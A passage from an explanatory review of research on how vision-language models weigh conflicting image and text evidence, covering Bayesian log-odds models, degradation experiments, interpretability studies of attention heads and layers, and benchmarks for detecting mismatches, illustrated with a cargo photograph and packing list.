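s = log [ P(t, v | five) / P(t, v | four) ] + π₀

where π₀ is the prior, the log-odds of "five" before the model has either source.

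The next step needs an assumption. If the text and the image are independent once the true number of tiers is fixed, then P(t, v | five) = P(t | five) × P(v | five), and likewise for "four". The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

s = e_T + e_V + π₀

Here e_T = log [ P(t | five) / P(t | four) ] is the strength of the text's evidence, and e_V is the same quantity for the image.

It is reasonable to assume the list and the photograph are independent if a clerk counted the load in the warehouse and somebody else photographed it on the dock. They aren't independent if the clerk filled in the list from the photograph, because a shadow that resembles a fifth tier would then cause the same error in both, and adding them would count that error twice. Barua and colleagues assume only that models treat the two sources as independent, which a model could do even when they aren't.

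Finally, they let the model give each source more or less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

A weight of 1 means that a source shifts the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone. The ratio β_T / β_V is the integration bias, and a value above 1 means that text has more weight than the picture. The evidence differs from question to question, but the weights stay the same for a given model and dataset.

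To measure the terms, the researchers ask the model the question four times: with no source, with only the text, with only the image, and with both. The log-odds with no source are π₀. Subtracting π₀ from the text-only log-odds gives e_T, and subtracting it from the image-only log-odds gives e_V. Without this subtraction, the sum would count the prior twice. The researchers then choose the two weights that best predict the log-odds with both sources.

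### The rule applied to the cargo

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model has no prior preference between "four" and "five". The list supplies evidence of 3, which is odds of about 20 to 1 for "five". The photograph supplies evidence of −2, which is odds of about 7 to 1 for "four".

| Case | Calculation | Log-odds | Chance of "five" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 1 | 3 − 2 | +1 | 73% |
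| Text weighted 0.6, image weighted 1 | 0.6 × 3 − 2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Same weights, stack partly hidden | 0.6 × 3 − 0.5 | +1.3 | 79% |

In the last case, something in front of the stack has weakened the photograph's evidence from −2 to −0.5. The model follows the text even though it gives vision more weight. Anyone who saw only its answers would conclude that it was biased towards text. A taller stack might have a similar effect, since the small models in the counting experiment became less sure of their counts above four objects.

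### Predicting answers to degraded inputs

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on 2,765 questions about documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes, including 2,000 from *Words or Vision*. They used six levels of blur for each image and six levels of corruption for each text, replacing between none and all of its words with random ones, which gave 36 combinations. They fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the answers for the 25 in which both were, using questions they had left out of the fitting.

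The table shows how much of the variation in the log-odds each rule explained for four small open models. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both, with weights of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add both, with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
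| Fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The interaction term lets the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image. Adding it improved the predictions by at most 0.001, as the independence assumption implies.

The first two rules were at a disadvantage because they have no fitted numbers. The fitted weights all lie between 0.43 and 0.93, so part of the improvement may come from predicting less extreme log-odds. But a random forest, a flexible program that can learn almost any relation between the same measurements and the answer, explained at most 0.015 more than the weighted sum. If models switched to whichever source made them more confident, the forest should have done much better.

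The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. In a second grid, the researchers blacked out random pixels and rewrote the texts to be progressively less informative. The first version of one text described the brand name Rossignol as clearly visible on a pair of skis, a later version mentioned only partial lettering, and the last described a skier weaving between gates, with no brand. The weights from the first grid explained the new results nearly as well as weights fitted to the new grid, with a difference of at most 0.021.

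The models were less consistent in how they weighted the prior. When the researchers let this weight vary, it stayed close to 1 for three of the models, as Bayes' rule requires, but fell to between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5.

### Why the text often wins

With clean inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence, for every model and every set of questions. This is partly by design, since the answer is mostly explicit in the texts, while the images need interpreting. Misreadings also lower the average strength of the image evidence. Given only the image, the models preferred its intended answer in 69% to 91% of cases, compared with 92% to 96% for the text.

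Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of vision. Gemma3 weighted the two about equally or slightly favoured text, at 0.96 to 1.27, and it followed the text more often than the other two models did. The tendency Deng and colleagues called "blind faith in text" may therefore require little or no bias towards text in how a model weights the two sources.

The rule also explains how one model can favour different sources on different questions. Multiplying Qwen3.5's average evidence by its weights gives contributions of +2.36 for the text and −2.48 for the image on documents, so the two nearly cancel out. On real-world scenes, the text contributes about the same (+2.27) but the image contributes only about half as much (−1.17), so the model favours the text.

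Even a slight blur made Qwen3.5 switch from the image to the text on documents, probably in part because the researchers had already shrunk the scans to about a fifteenth of their original pixel count to match the photographs. A full-size scan of a packing list should withstand more blur.

Noisy measurements tend to make the fitted weights too small, which can distort their ratio. To check for this, Barua and colleagues also fitted the rule to averages over many questions. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V still clearly weighted vision more. Gemma3's ratio on real-world scenes fell from 1.27 to 0.95, so its apparent bias towards text there is not reliable.

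Larger versions of three of the models, with up to 12 billion parameters, followed the same rule about as closely. Gemma3-12B weighted vision somewhat more than text, at 0.80 to 0.90, unlike the 4-billion-parameter version. Giving text less weight may be one reason larger models resist false captions better, but three pairs of models are too few to establish this.

Barua and colleagues don't claim that the models reason optimally, and their rule doesn't predict what weights a new model will have. They varied the evidence but not the prior. They used the probabilities of two given answers, whereas users receive a written reply. When the models could reason before choosing between the two answers, their choice matched the sign of the log-odds in 75% to 82% of the cases in which they chose consistently. Among the third of cases with the largest log-odds, the match rate was 82% to 94%.

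### When damage to the picture matters more

If the weights and the evidence are separate, degrading the text can have a very different effect from degrading the image. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) found that which of the two has the larger effect depends on the task.

The researchers used two kinds of material. In the first, the image showed the words of one arithmetic problem and the text contained another problem with a different answer. The problems came from GSM8K and SVAMP, two collections of word problems. The second, ChartQA-Conflict, paired 229 charts with written reports that gave a different answer to the same question. In one example, California's 2019 poverty rate is 11.8% in the chart and 14.8% in the report.

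They then degraded one source in steps and left the other clean. At the heaviest level, the image was blurry, noisy and low in contrast, or the text had lost or changed about 35% of its characters. Let R_T be the shift in log-odds towards the image when the text is degraded, and R_I the shift towards the text when the image is degraded. For each item, the researchers calculated

A = R_T − R_I

which is positive if degrading the text has the larger effect. The table gives the median for each model.

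| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ChartQA-Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +1.11 | +1.39 | −1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 |
| Idefics3-8B | +3.88 | +6.00 | −2.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.95 | +3.52 | −1.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.62 | +1.23 | −0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +1.31 | +3.55 | −0.96 |

Degrading the text shifted five of the six models more than degrading the image did on arithmetic, but all six shifted more with a degraded image on the charts. The chart result was the same when the researchers replaced each chart with a picture of a plain table, so the bars and axes are not the reason for it.

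Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, repeated the chart result. Their log-odds were not available, so Ghosh and colleagues counted their written answers. Both models already favoured the chart when both sources were clean, so degrading the report could hardly push them further towards it. This makes the commercial results weaker evidence than the log-odds, which have no such ceiling. GPT-5.6-Luna also matched the arithmetic result. Degrading the text moved a net 61% of its answers towards the image, and degrading the image moved 32% towards the text. Another open model, InternVL2-8B, showed the opposite pattern on the charts, shifting more when the report was degraded.

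### Whether one rule fits both results

The additive rule can accommodate this reversal without any change in the weights. Let D_T and D_V be the amounts of evidence that the damage removes from the text and the image. The prior and the clean source cancel out, so

A = β_T D_T − β_V D_V

With both weights equal to 1, A is +2 if the damage removes 3 units of evidence from the text and 1 from the image, and −1 if it removes 2 from the text and 3 from the image.

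The arithmetic results fit this reading. Even heavy damage to the image moved the log-odds on GSM8K by less than 0.07 for four of the six models, which suggests that the undamaged image had supplied little evidence. The log-odds were for immediate answers, without any working, and these models may have got little from a picture of a word problem when answering that way. On the charts, damaging the image moved every model's log-odds by about 2 or more.

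Ghosh and colleagues checked whether the damage was simply worse for one source. They divided each shift by the share of accuracy the model lost when given only the damaged source, and the reversal remained. But accuracy is a poor measure of how much evidence a source supplies. Suppose a clean text supplies 4 units of evidence and a clean image supplies 1, each enough for a correct answer, and heavy damage removes all the evidence from either. Accuracy then falls by the same share for both sources, but the log-odds shift four times as much for the text. The adjusted figures could therefore reverse between tasks even if the weight given to each source stayed the same.

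None of this shows that the weights stayed the same. The rule can explain either result after the fact, so testing it requires measurements of e_T and e_V at each level of damage. The study instead reports accuracy for each source alone. Barua and colleagues also found that the same model's weights differed between types of material. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an integration bias of 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs.

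The arithmetic pairs are also an odd test of the rule, because the rule describes how a model weighs two answers to one question, and here the two sources contain different problems. If one problem is garbled, the model may just solve the one it can read. The chart task is closer to the cargo case.

### Relative uncertainty

In an earlier study, *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They gave six open models images of coloured shapes, along with a text that gave the wrong colour for one shape. They made the images harder by shrinking that shape and adding as many as 70 others, some of which partly covered it. They made the texts harder by adding steps of reasoning. For example, an easy text says that the triangle is blue, while a harder one says that the triangle is the same colour as a pentagon and that the pentagon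 is blue.

To measure how unsure a model was with each source alone, they used entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the words or word fragments the model could answer with, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. The relative uncertainty is

U = 2 (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

If H is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, U is −1, which means the model is more certain about the text.

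For all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as U rose. The curves crossed 50% at different values of U, and the researchers use this balance point to measure each model's inherent preference. The Qwen models had balance points below zero, so the text had to be clearly easier before they followed it as often as the image. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

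Accounting for uncertainty can reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because more of the images were easy for it. After adjusting for uncertainty, the researchers found that Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images.

The balance point resembles the integration bias, but the two measures give different results for Qwen2.5-VL. Barua and colleagues found that its 3-billion-parameter version gave text slightly to considerably more weight, while its 7-billion-parameter version weighted both sources about equally. The two studies used different tasks, and balance points also varied a lot between datasets within Zhang and colleagues' study, so "inherent" is too strong a word.

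The formula may also cause some of the movement. Because it divides by the total entropy, U is −1 both for entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 and for entropies of 0.5 and 1.5. In the first case the model is almost certain of two incompatible answers, and in the second it is unsure of both. When the researchers separated cases by low and high total entropy, the downward trend held in both groups, but the balance points shifted slightly.

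They also examined how the preference develops inside the model, using the logit lens, a technique that shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. Near the balance point, the leading answer switched back and forth between the image's colour and the text's. LLaVA-1.6-7B switched 1.43 times on average in these cases, compared with 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier. In the clear cases, the models settled on an answer in the early to middle layers.

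The switching seems to depend on a real contradiction. When the text gave a colour for some other shape, LLaVA-1.5-7B switched only 0.35 times on average. Zhang and colleagues describe the switching as the mechanism behind the models' hesitation, but it could equally be a by-product of two answers being almost tied, since a tiny change from one layer to the next is then enough to put the other answer ahead.

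### Comparison with an ideal observer

The studies so far show that models respond to the strength of the evidence, but not whether they respond enough. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this by comparing six open models with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of both sources.

The models had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruler. An image showed the marker as a blob, more or less blurred, and a sentence gave the position as an exact value or a range. The two disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10. If the errors of both sources follow a bell curve, the ideal weight on the image is

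w = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²)

where σ_V and σ_T are the typical sizes of the errors. Suppose the image shows 0.60 with a typical error of 0.05, and the text says 0.50 with a typical error of 0.10. Then w is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, and the ideal answer is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. A model that answers 0.52 has given the image a weight of only 0.2.

All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer did, but they increased it by less than the ideal observer. The increase was 99% of the ideal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B, about 60% for two others, 30% for Idefics3-8B, and 23% for Phi-4-multimodal.

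These figures are generous, because they are calculated as if the midpoint of a range were its most likely value. A sentence that puts the marker between 0.4 and 0.6 gives no reason to prefer 0.5, so if the image shows 0.58, the answer should be about 0.58. The increases were between 11% and 82% of those expected from an ideal observer that takes this into account.

Some errors favoured the image. With a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B put 70% of the weight on the image, which Xie and Alanwar regard as too much. But 39% to 78% of answers exactly repeated the midpoint of the range stated in the text. An average weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often meant that the model copied the text in most answers and read the ruler in the rest.

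This seems to contradict the finding that models combine their sources instead of choosing one. Both can be true if the combined evidence determines how probable each answer is and the model then gives the most probable one. The reply would show no compromise even though both sources had influenced it. A count of carton tiers can't sensibly fall between "four" and "five", so a user who reads "five" can't tell whether the model was nearly undecided.

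A second experiment varied the prior, which Barua and colleagues had not done. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and asked models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". Naming the object made models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown. As the researchers removed more of the colour from the photograph, this effect grew relative to the model's other answers in five of the six models. The additive rule predicts this growth, since a fixed prior counts for more as the evidence weakens. However, a full Bayesian prediction based on each model's own probabilities failed an accuracy check, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

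Training may explain these weights. Xie and Alanwar suspected that a model learns to ignore a source that adds no information during training, and they tested this on robot-control models, which turn images and instructions into movements. In scenes where only the instruction had identified the task in training, OpenVLA-OFT followed a changed instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had also identified the task, it did so at most 1% of the time. Another model, π0.5, still followed the changed instruction 28% of the time in scenes of the second kind.

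The researchers then added a coloured square to every training image to identify the task, which made the instruction redundant. The robot still followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% without the square. It had already learned to use instructions before this training began, so learning what the square meant would have helped it little. Which source a model ignores therefore depends on what it could already use, as well as on redundancy.

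## What happens inside the model during a conflict

A model that counts four tiers from the cargo photograph alone may answer "five" when the packing list is attached. Either the list kept the model from detecting the four tiers (a failure of perception), or the model detected them but a later stage of processing favored the list (a failure of arbitration). The additive rule can't distinguish these explanations, because it predicts the answer without specifying where in the network the evidence is combined.

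Researchers use three methods to study what happens inside a model during a conflict. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the colour of a banana, from the model's internal state. The logit lens shows which answer scores highest at an intermediate layer. Activation patching copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Probes and the logit lens show only what the internal state contains, whereas patching tests whether that state affects the answer.

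### Router heads

Hua and colleagues tested whether models can report what a picture or its contradictory caption contains. They used five image collections and gave five options per question, including the picture's class and the caption's class. Probes on four 7-billion-parameter models recovered both classes very accurately after the early layers, whichever source the question was about, so the models had encoded both.

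Pictures and captions differed in how strongly they shaped the model's internal state. The researchers clustered the states and checked whether the clusters matched the pictures or the captions. On CIFAR-100, Qwen2.5-VL's clusters matched the captions even when the question was about the picture, and the model reported only 31.4% of the pictures correctly. On Pascal VOC, the clusters matched whichever source the question was about, and accuracy on pictures was 91.7%. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may partly explain the difference.

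The more strongly the clusters favoured the requested source, the more accurate the answers were, with a correlation of 0.94 across models and collections. The correlation is less impressive because it was measured at the last layer, where the model's state is about to be turned into the answer.

The researchers then multiplied the output of one attention head at a time by factors from −10 to 10, using 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC. Some heads in Qwen2.5-VL promoted the picture's answer regardless of the question, and others promoted the caption's. A few, which the researchers call router heads, promoted the answer from whichever source the question asked about. The table shows accuracy with one head of each kind amplified tenfold.

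| Amplified head | Pascal VOC, picture | Pascal VOC, caption | CIFAR-10, picture | CIFAR-10, caption | Bird colours, picture | Bird colours, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% | 60.8% | 73.2% |
| Picture-promoting head | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% | 63.1% | 43.5% |
| Caption-promoting head | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% | 40.3% | 95.6% |

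The researchers chose the heads using Pascal VOC, so the CIFAR-10 and bird results are a fairer test. The router head helped with the CIFAR-10 pictures but lowered accuracy on the bird captions by 4.9 points. Even with the picture-promoting head amplified, the model got more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, so a single head doesn't determine the answer. Amplifying a head tenfold also shows what it can do, but its normal effect may be much smaller.

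### Steering thirty heads at once

Pan and colleagues used patching to choose a group of heads. They ran each conflict with both sources, with only the picture and with only the text, then copied one head's output from each single-source run into the run with both. They measured how far the picture-only output shifted the log-odds towards the picture's answer and how far the text-only output shifted them towards the text's. The head's score for that conflict was the smaller of the two shifts, so a high score required both. Ten conflicts were enough to select 30 heads from over 1,000.

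Without intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer matched the picture in 47.3% of conflicts. Directing these 30 heads' attention to the picture raised that to 79.5%, and directing it to the text made the answer match the text in 86.8% of conflicts. Directing 30 random heads to the picture left the share of answers matching the picture almost unchanged at 47.5%, while random heads from the same layers raised it to 54.8%. Directing every head to the picture raised it to 77.1%, no better than directing the chosen 30.

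This steering nearly hides the text from those heads. A head weights each token in proportion to e raised to its attention score. The researchers add up to 30 to the scores of the picture's tokens and subtract the same amount from the text's, which multiplies the ratio of picture to text weights by up to e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. Removing the text from the prompt gave 85.4%, somewhat better than the steering.

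The result shows that the picture still contained a usable answer in many of the conflicts the model had got wrong. It doesn't show that the model had already computed that answer before the text overrode it, because the heads may have extracted it from the picture only as a result of the steering.

### Where the answer becomes fixed

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* compares two models on CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled dataset of pictures paired with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the picture in only 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. According to the logit lens, LLaVA's answer settles around the middle of the network, while Qwen's leading answer flips sharply in the late layers.

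The researchers then replaced the output of the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, unlike attention heads. They did this in the layers where each model's answer is settled. This changed 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The paper attributes the gap to the decision being concentrated in a few places in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA.

But the two percentages are calculated from very different shares of each model's answers. If every answer that didn't follow the picture followed the text, 19.3% of Qwen's answers and 90.8% of LLaVA's followed the text. On that assumption, the replacement changed about 14% of all of Qwen's answers and 21% of all of LLaVA's. Qwen's few text-following answers may also have been near-ties that were easy to change. The contrast is therefore weak evidence of a difference in architecture.

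Further tests suggest that the MLPs amplify the text's answer only when a conflicting text is present, and don't act as a switch on their own. The researchers could also push either model towards the picture or the text by adding a vector to its internal state. The paper reports that its findings also hold for natural photographs from the COCO collection.

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traced the same kind of conflict by measuring the log-odds of the picture's answer against the text's at each layer. When LLaVA-1.6-7B wrongly followed the text, the picture's answer was ahead on average in the early and middle layers, but the text's answer overtook it in the late layers. The researchers also compared the average log-odds before and after the layer where the prediction changed most. The average shifted towards the text in 85% of the failures and towards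 the picture in 89% of the conflicts that the model got right.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can start with the picture's answer and then abandon it. The evidence is weakened by how the researchers excluded ordinary misreadings. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the text agreed with the picture, but a model could have answered those from the text alone.

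Restoring earlier predictions that had been confident and then faded raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy in conflicts from 42.4% to 49.5%, but most failures remained. Either many of them have another cause or the method misses many late reversals.

The two studies also place the turning point in LLaVA-1.6 at different depths. Li and colleagues found that it typically comes about three quarters of the way through the network, but varies widely between questions. CLEVR-CONFLICT places it near the middle. A given model may not have a single layer where the turning point occurs.

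### When the picture contradicts stored knowledge

Two other studies from 2026 use pictures that contradict the model's stored knowledge, such as a picture of a blue banana, rather than captions that contradict the picture.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, mainly on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. The logit lens showed that the colour in the picture overtook the remembered one between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. By the last layer, the picture's colour was ahead in 58% to 96% of the pictures. This share was higher in larger versions, rising in InternVL2 from 58% with 8 billion parameters to 87% with 26 billion.

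To test whether the failures began with perception, the researchers compared each model's internal state for the blue banana with its state for a yellow one. A large difference means the model registered the change. The average difference in the successful cases was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that in the failures. Probes also recovered the colour about equally well in both groups. The models thus seem to have registered "blue" about as clearly when they answered "yellow" as when they answered correctly.

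The groups may not match the models' answers, though. By the logit-lens count, InternVL2 favoured the picture's colour in 58% of cases, but its accuracy on a held-out subset of the same pictures was 83.6%. Some of the cases counted as failures were therefore probably correct answers.

The paper also reports that, across seven models, success rate correlates far more strongly with the final-layer margin between the two colours (0.85) than with the strength of the visual encoding (0.20). But a model counts as successful when the picture's colour scores higher than the other colour at the final layer, so a strong correlation with the margin is almost guaranteed by definition.

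The patching experiment ran a model on the blue banana but replaced one layer's state with the same layer's state from a run on the yellow banana. Replacing it at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. Replacing only the image positions produced most or all of this effect, while replacing only the text positions changed at most 2% of answers.

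This shows that the models use the colour information at the image positions. However, the experiment starts with answers that followed the picture and then removes the blue banana, so it can't show why the models answer "yellow" when they fail. A steering test addressed the failures more directly. Adding the average difference between recoloured and normal pictures to the internal state of three models raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points. For InternVL2, this worked best in an early layer and had almost no effect at the layer where the picture's colour overtakes the remembered one.

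The other study found the opposite problem. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour a strawberry usually is. The models did well on the question about the picture, but their accuracy on the question about the usual colour fell from over 90% with normal pictures to between 18% and 56% with recoloured ones, because they often reported the colour they saw.

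Lietzow and colleagues kept the pictures for which a model correctly answered both a question about an object's usual colour and one about the picture. They then copied the model's internal state from one question into the other. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the attention heads had a strong effect. Switching off the heads that helped carry the answer flipped 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that the models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

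Some of those heads redirect information, and others, in late layers, write the answer. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues also found a small set of heads that mediate conflicts between pictures and stored knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues repeated their test on pictures from that study's dataset, which go beyond colour. Ablation flipped 38% to 59% of the answers from memory and 4% to 14% of those from the picture, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

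The main test changed only the question, so some of these heads may carry the instruction to use memory rather than the memory itself, which would make them similar to router heads. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also selected heads by changing only the picture. Switching those heads off flipped between 2% and 41% of the answers about the picture, depending on the model. Answers from the picture can therefore depend on particular heads too, though less than answers from memory do.

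The studies' results also seem to conflict on the effect of patching the last position of the prompt. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that this switched at most 1% of answers to the picture's alternative, while Lietzow and colleagues found large effects. This is probably because the first study swapped pictures and the second swapped questions. After a patch at the last position, later layers can reread the original colour from the image positions. The second study also found its effects mainly in the second half of the network, where much of the relevant information may already have reached the last position.

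### What carries over to captions

Tang and colleagues warn that conflicts between picture and text may work differently from conflicts between picture and stored knowledge, even though the same kind of probe can detect both. Hua and colleagues also found, using probes, that models took in pictures they then misreported, so this can happen in both kinds of conflict, though the details may differ.

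In the banana experiment, the text positions had almost no effect because the question didn't contain the wrong colour. But attention heads can copy the wrong number from a packing list, as they appear to do when a prompt overstates a count.

Models also don't follow the picture by default in every kind of conflict. The same model can follow the picture over its memory, but follow text in the prompt over the picture. Lietzow and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) gave the usual colour of a recoloured object only 21.7% of the time, even when they asked for it. Yet when the text contradicted the picture in CLEVR-CONFLICT, LLaVA-1.6 followed the picture in only 9.2% of cases.

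### How far the evidence supports arbitration

The experiments make it unlikely that the models take in nothing from the picture, at least for colours and familiar objects. It is more plausible that they register both the picture and the text but fail to resolve the conflict between them. The probes alone don't establish this, because a classifier can recover information that the model never uses. In the omni models, for example, the internal signal that best predicted disagreement had almost no influence on the answer. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found a conflict signal in the middle layers of LLaVA-OneVision, but the signal had a nonlinear relationship with how confidently the model resolved the conflict.

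Perception and arbitration also overlap. When Pan and colleagues heavily blurred the pictures, Qwen3-VL could still answer most questions from the picture alone, though its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 65.1%. When the text conflicted with the picture, the share of answers that followed the picture fell much further, from 47.3% to 3.2%. Because the blur caused this drop, it would be misleading to call it purely a failure of arbitration.

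The outcome of a conflict may also depend on how early the model recognizes what a picture shows. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) examines conflicts between context and stored knowledge in which the model sees an entity as a picture. The researchers suspected that pictures take more layers than words to become concepts the language model can use, so the context comes too late to suppress the remembered answer. They copied the visual state from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers to process it. The model's preference for the remembered answer then fell to nearly the level found with text.

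An intervention can change a model's answer without repairing the process that produced it. Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B away from pictures in conflicts where it favoured them too much. On their scale from −100 (always the text) to 100 (always the picture), its preference for pictures fell from 77.8 to 60.0 when the sources were given in one order. In the other order, where the model already favoured the text, its bias towards text grew. The steering shifted the model towards text in both orders but didn't make it better at choosing between sources.

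Most of these interventions used open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched models with up to 72 billion, but steered only the smaller ones. It remains unknown whether the leading closed models have similar heads or settle conflicts at similar depths.

The arbitration account is harder to apply to dense stacks, because counting requires the model to separate many similar items, whereas a banana's colour fills a large area of the picture. Much of GPT-4o's difficulty with partly covered patterns seemed to be in finding the objects. Li and colleagues include counting questions, but their 85% figure combines six types of question.

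For the cargo photograph, researchers could train a probe to recover the number of tiers when the model has only the picture, then apply it when the model also has the list. If the probe still recovered "four" while the model wrote "five", the count from the picture would still be present inside the model. If the probe failed, the list might have disrupted the count, or the model might have stored it in a form the probe couldn't read. Patching, which here means copying the model's internal state from the picture-only run into the run with the list, could help distinguish between these.

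## Whether models notice and report the disagreement

Even if a probe found "four" inside a model that had written "five", the user would see only "five". To warn the user, the model has to detect that the photograph and the packing list conflict, identify where they conflict (the number of tiers, rather than the width of the load), answer the question well despite the conflict, and mention the conflict in its reply.

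A model can have some of these abilities without the others. Suppose the user asks how many tiers the photograph shows and the model replies "four". This reply would get full marks on a test that treats the image as correct. But if the shipper did load four tiers, the list is wrong and the reply doesn't say so. The wrong total of 30 cartons may then go into the manifest and the invoice. A reply such as "these documents seem inconsistent" reports the disagreement but doesn't locate it, so the user still has to search every line.

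Researchers count a conflict as detected if the model states that its sources disagree, whichever answer it then gives. In most tests, they prompt the model for this statement, so the results don't show whether it would have made it unprompted.

A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of consistent cases that the model calls conflicts. A program that always answers "conflict" detects every conflict. When conflicts are rare, even a fairly good detector can give mostly false warnings. Suppose the photograph and the list conflict for 20 of 1,000 shipments, and a model flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The model gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its warnings are correct.

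### Misleading text in a scene

*SIGNPOST-Bench* tests models on conflicts between a scene and the writing in it. The model has to work out where a photograph was taken. The researchers made four edited versions of each of 5,111 photographs: one with the selected text erased, one with text that suits the place, one with unrelated text, and one with text that names a place on another continent. Everything else in the scene was meant to stay the same.

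The main score for a guess that is d kilometres from the true location is

100 × e^(−0.005d)

A perfect guess scores 100, a guess 138 km away scores 50, and one 1,000 km away scores less than 1. The text bias score is the error with edited text minus the error with the text erased, so a positive value means the edited text made the guess worse. The trap-fit rate is the share of guesses within 50 km of the place named in the misleading text.

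Across 20 models, the average score was 47.1 with the original photographs and 29.9 with the misleading ones, and the median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. Part of this drop came from the loss of genuine clues. Erasing the text lowered the score by 9.4 points on average, so the misleading text accounts for only about 8 points of the 17-point drop. The trap-fit rate ranged from 6.5% to 20.1%.

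These results don't show whether the models would have reported the conflict. The prompt allowed only coordinates in the answer, so a model that followed it could not mention the conflict.

The researchers therefore asked two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the text and the scene agreed. In one of the prompts, they also warned the models about conflicts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
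|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected, no warning | 14.2% | 32.8% |
| Conflicts detected, with warning | 49.0% | 19.3% |
| Location score, no warning | 38.3 | 15.1 |
| Location score, with warning | 37.3 | 18.7 |

With the warning, neither model improved at both detecting conflicts and guessing locations. Gemini detected over three times as many conflicts, but its location guesses became slightly worse on average. On Chinese street views, where its detection rate rose the most (from 10.9% to 58.8%), its location score fell from 28.1 to 20.1. GPT-4o-mini detected fewer conflicts but had a higher location score in all four photo collections.

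The two abilities improved together on one photograph from Virginia, though the averages show that this example isn't typical. Without the warning, Gemini detected no conflict, relied on a sign that pointed to Sydney, and was wrong by more than 15,000 km. With the warning, it reported the conflict, relied on the scene, and came within 6 km of the correct location.

A third prompt, which asked only whether the visible text fitted the scene, produced detection rates of 35.2% for Gemini and 13.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Which model seems better at detecting conflicts therefore depends on the prompt. The researchers warn against generalising from two models.

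The benchmark also gives no false-alarm rate, so Gemini's 49% might partly reflect a greater tendency to report conflicts even where there are none. Some missed conflicts may have been reasonable judgements. For example, a shop sign with a foreign place name doesn't strictly contradict the street around it, since businesses often borrow such names.

### Finding the mismatch

MMIR, the benchmark of webpages, slides and posters by Yan and colleagues, tests whether models can locate a planted conflict by identifying the part of the page, or the pair of parts, responsible for it. For example, a product may be caffeinated according to its title but caffeine-free according to its description. A page has 25 parts on average, so a random guess would rarely be right.

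The models first answered in their own words. In a second condition, they chose from written descriptions of the parts.

| Model | Own words | Choosing from descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 47.8% |
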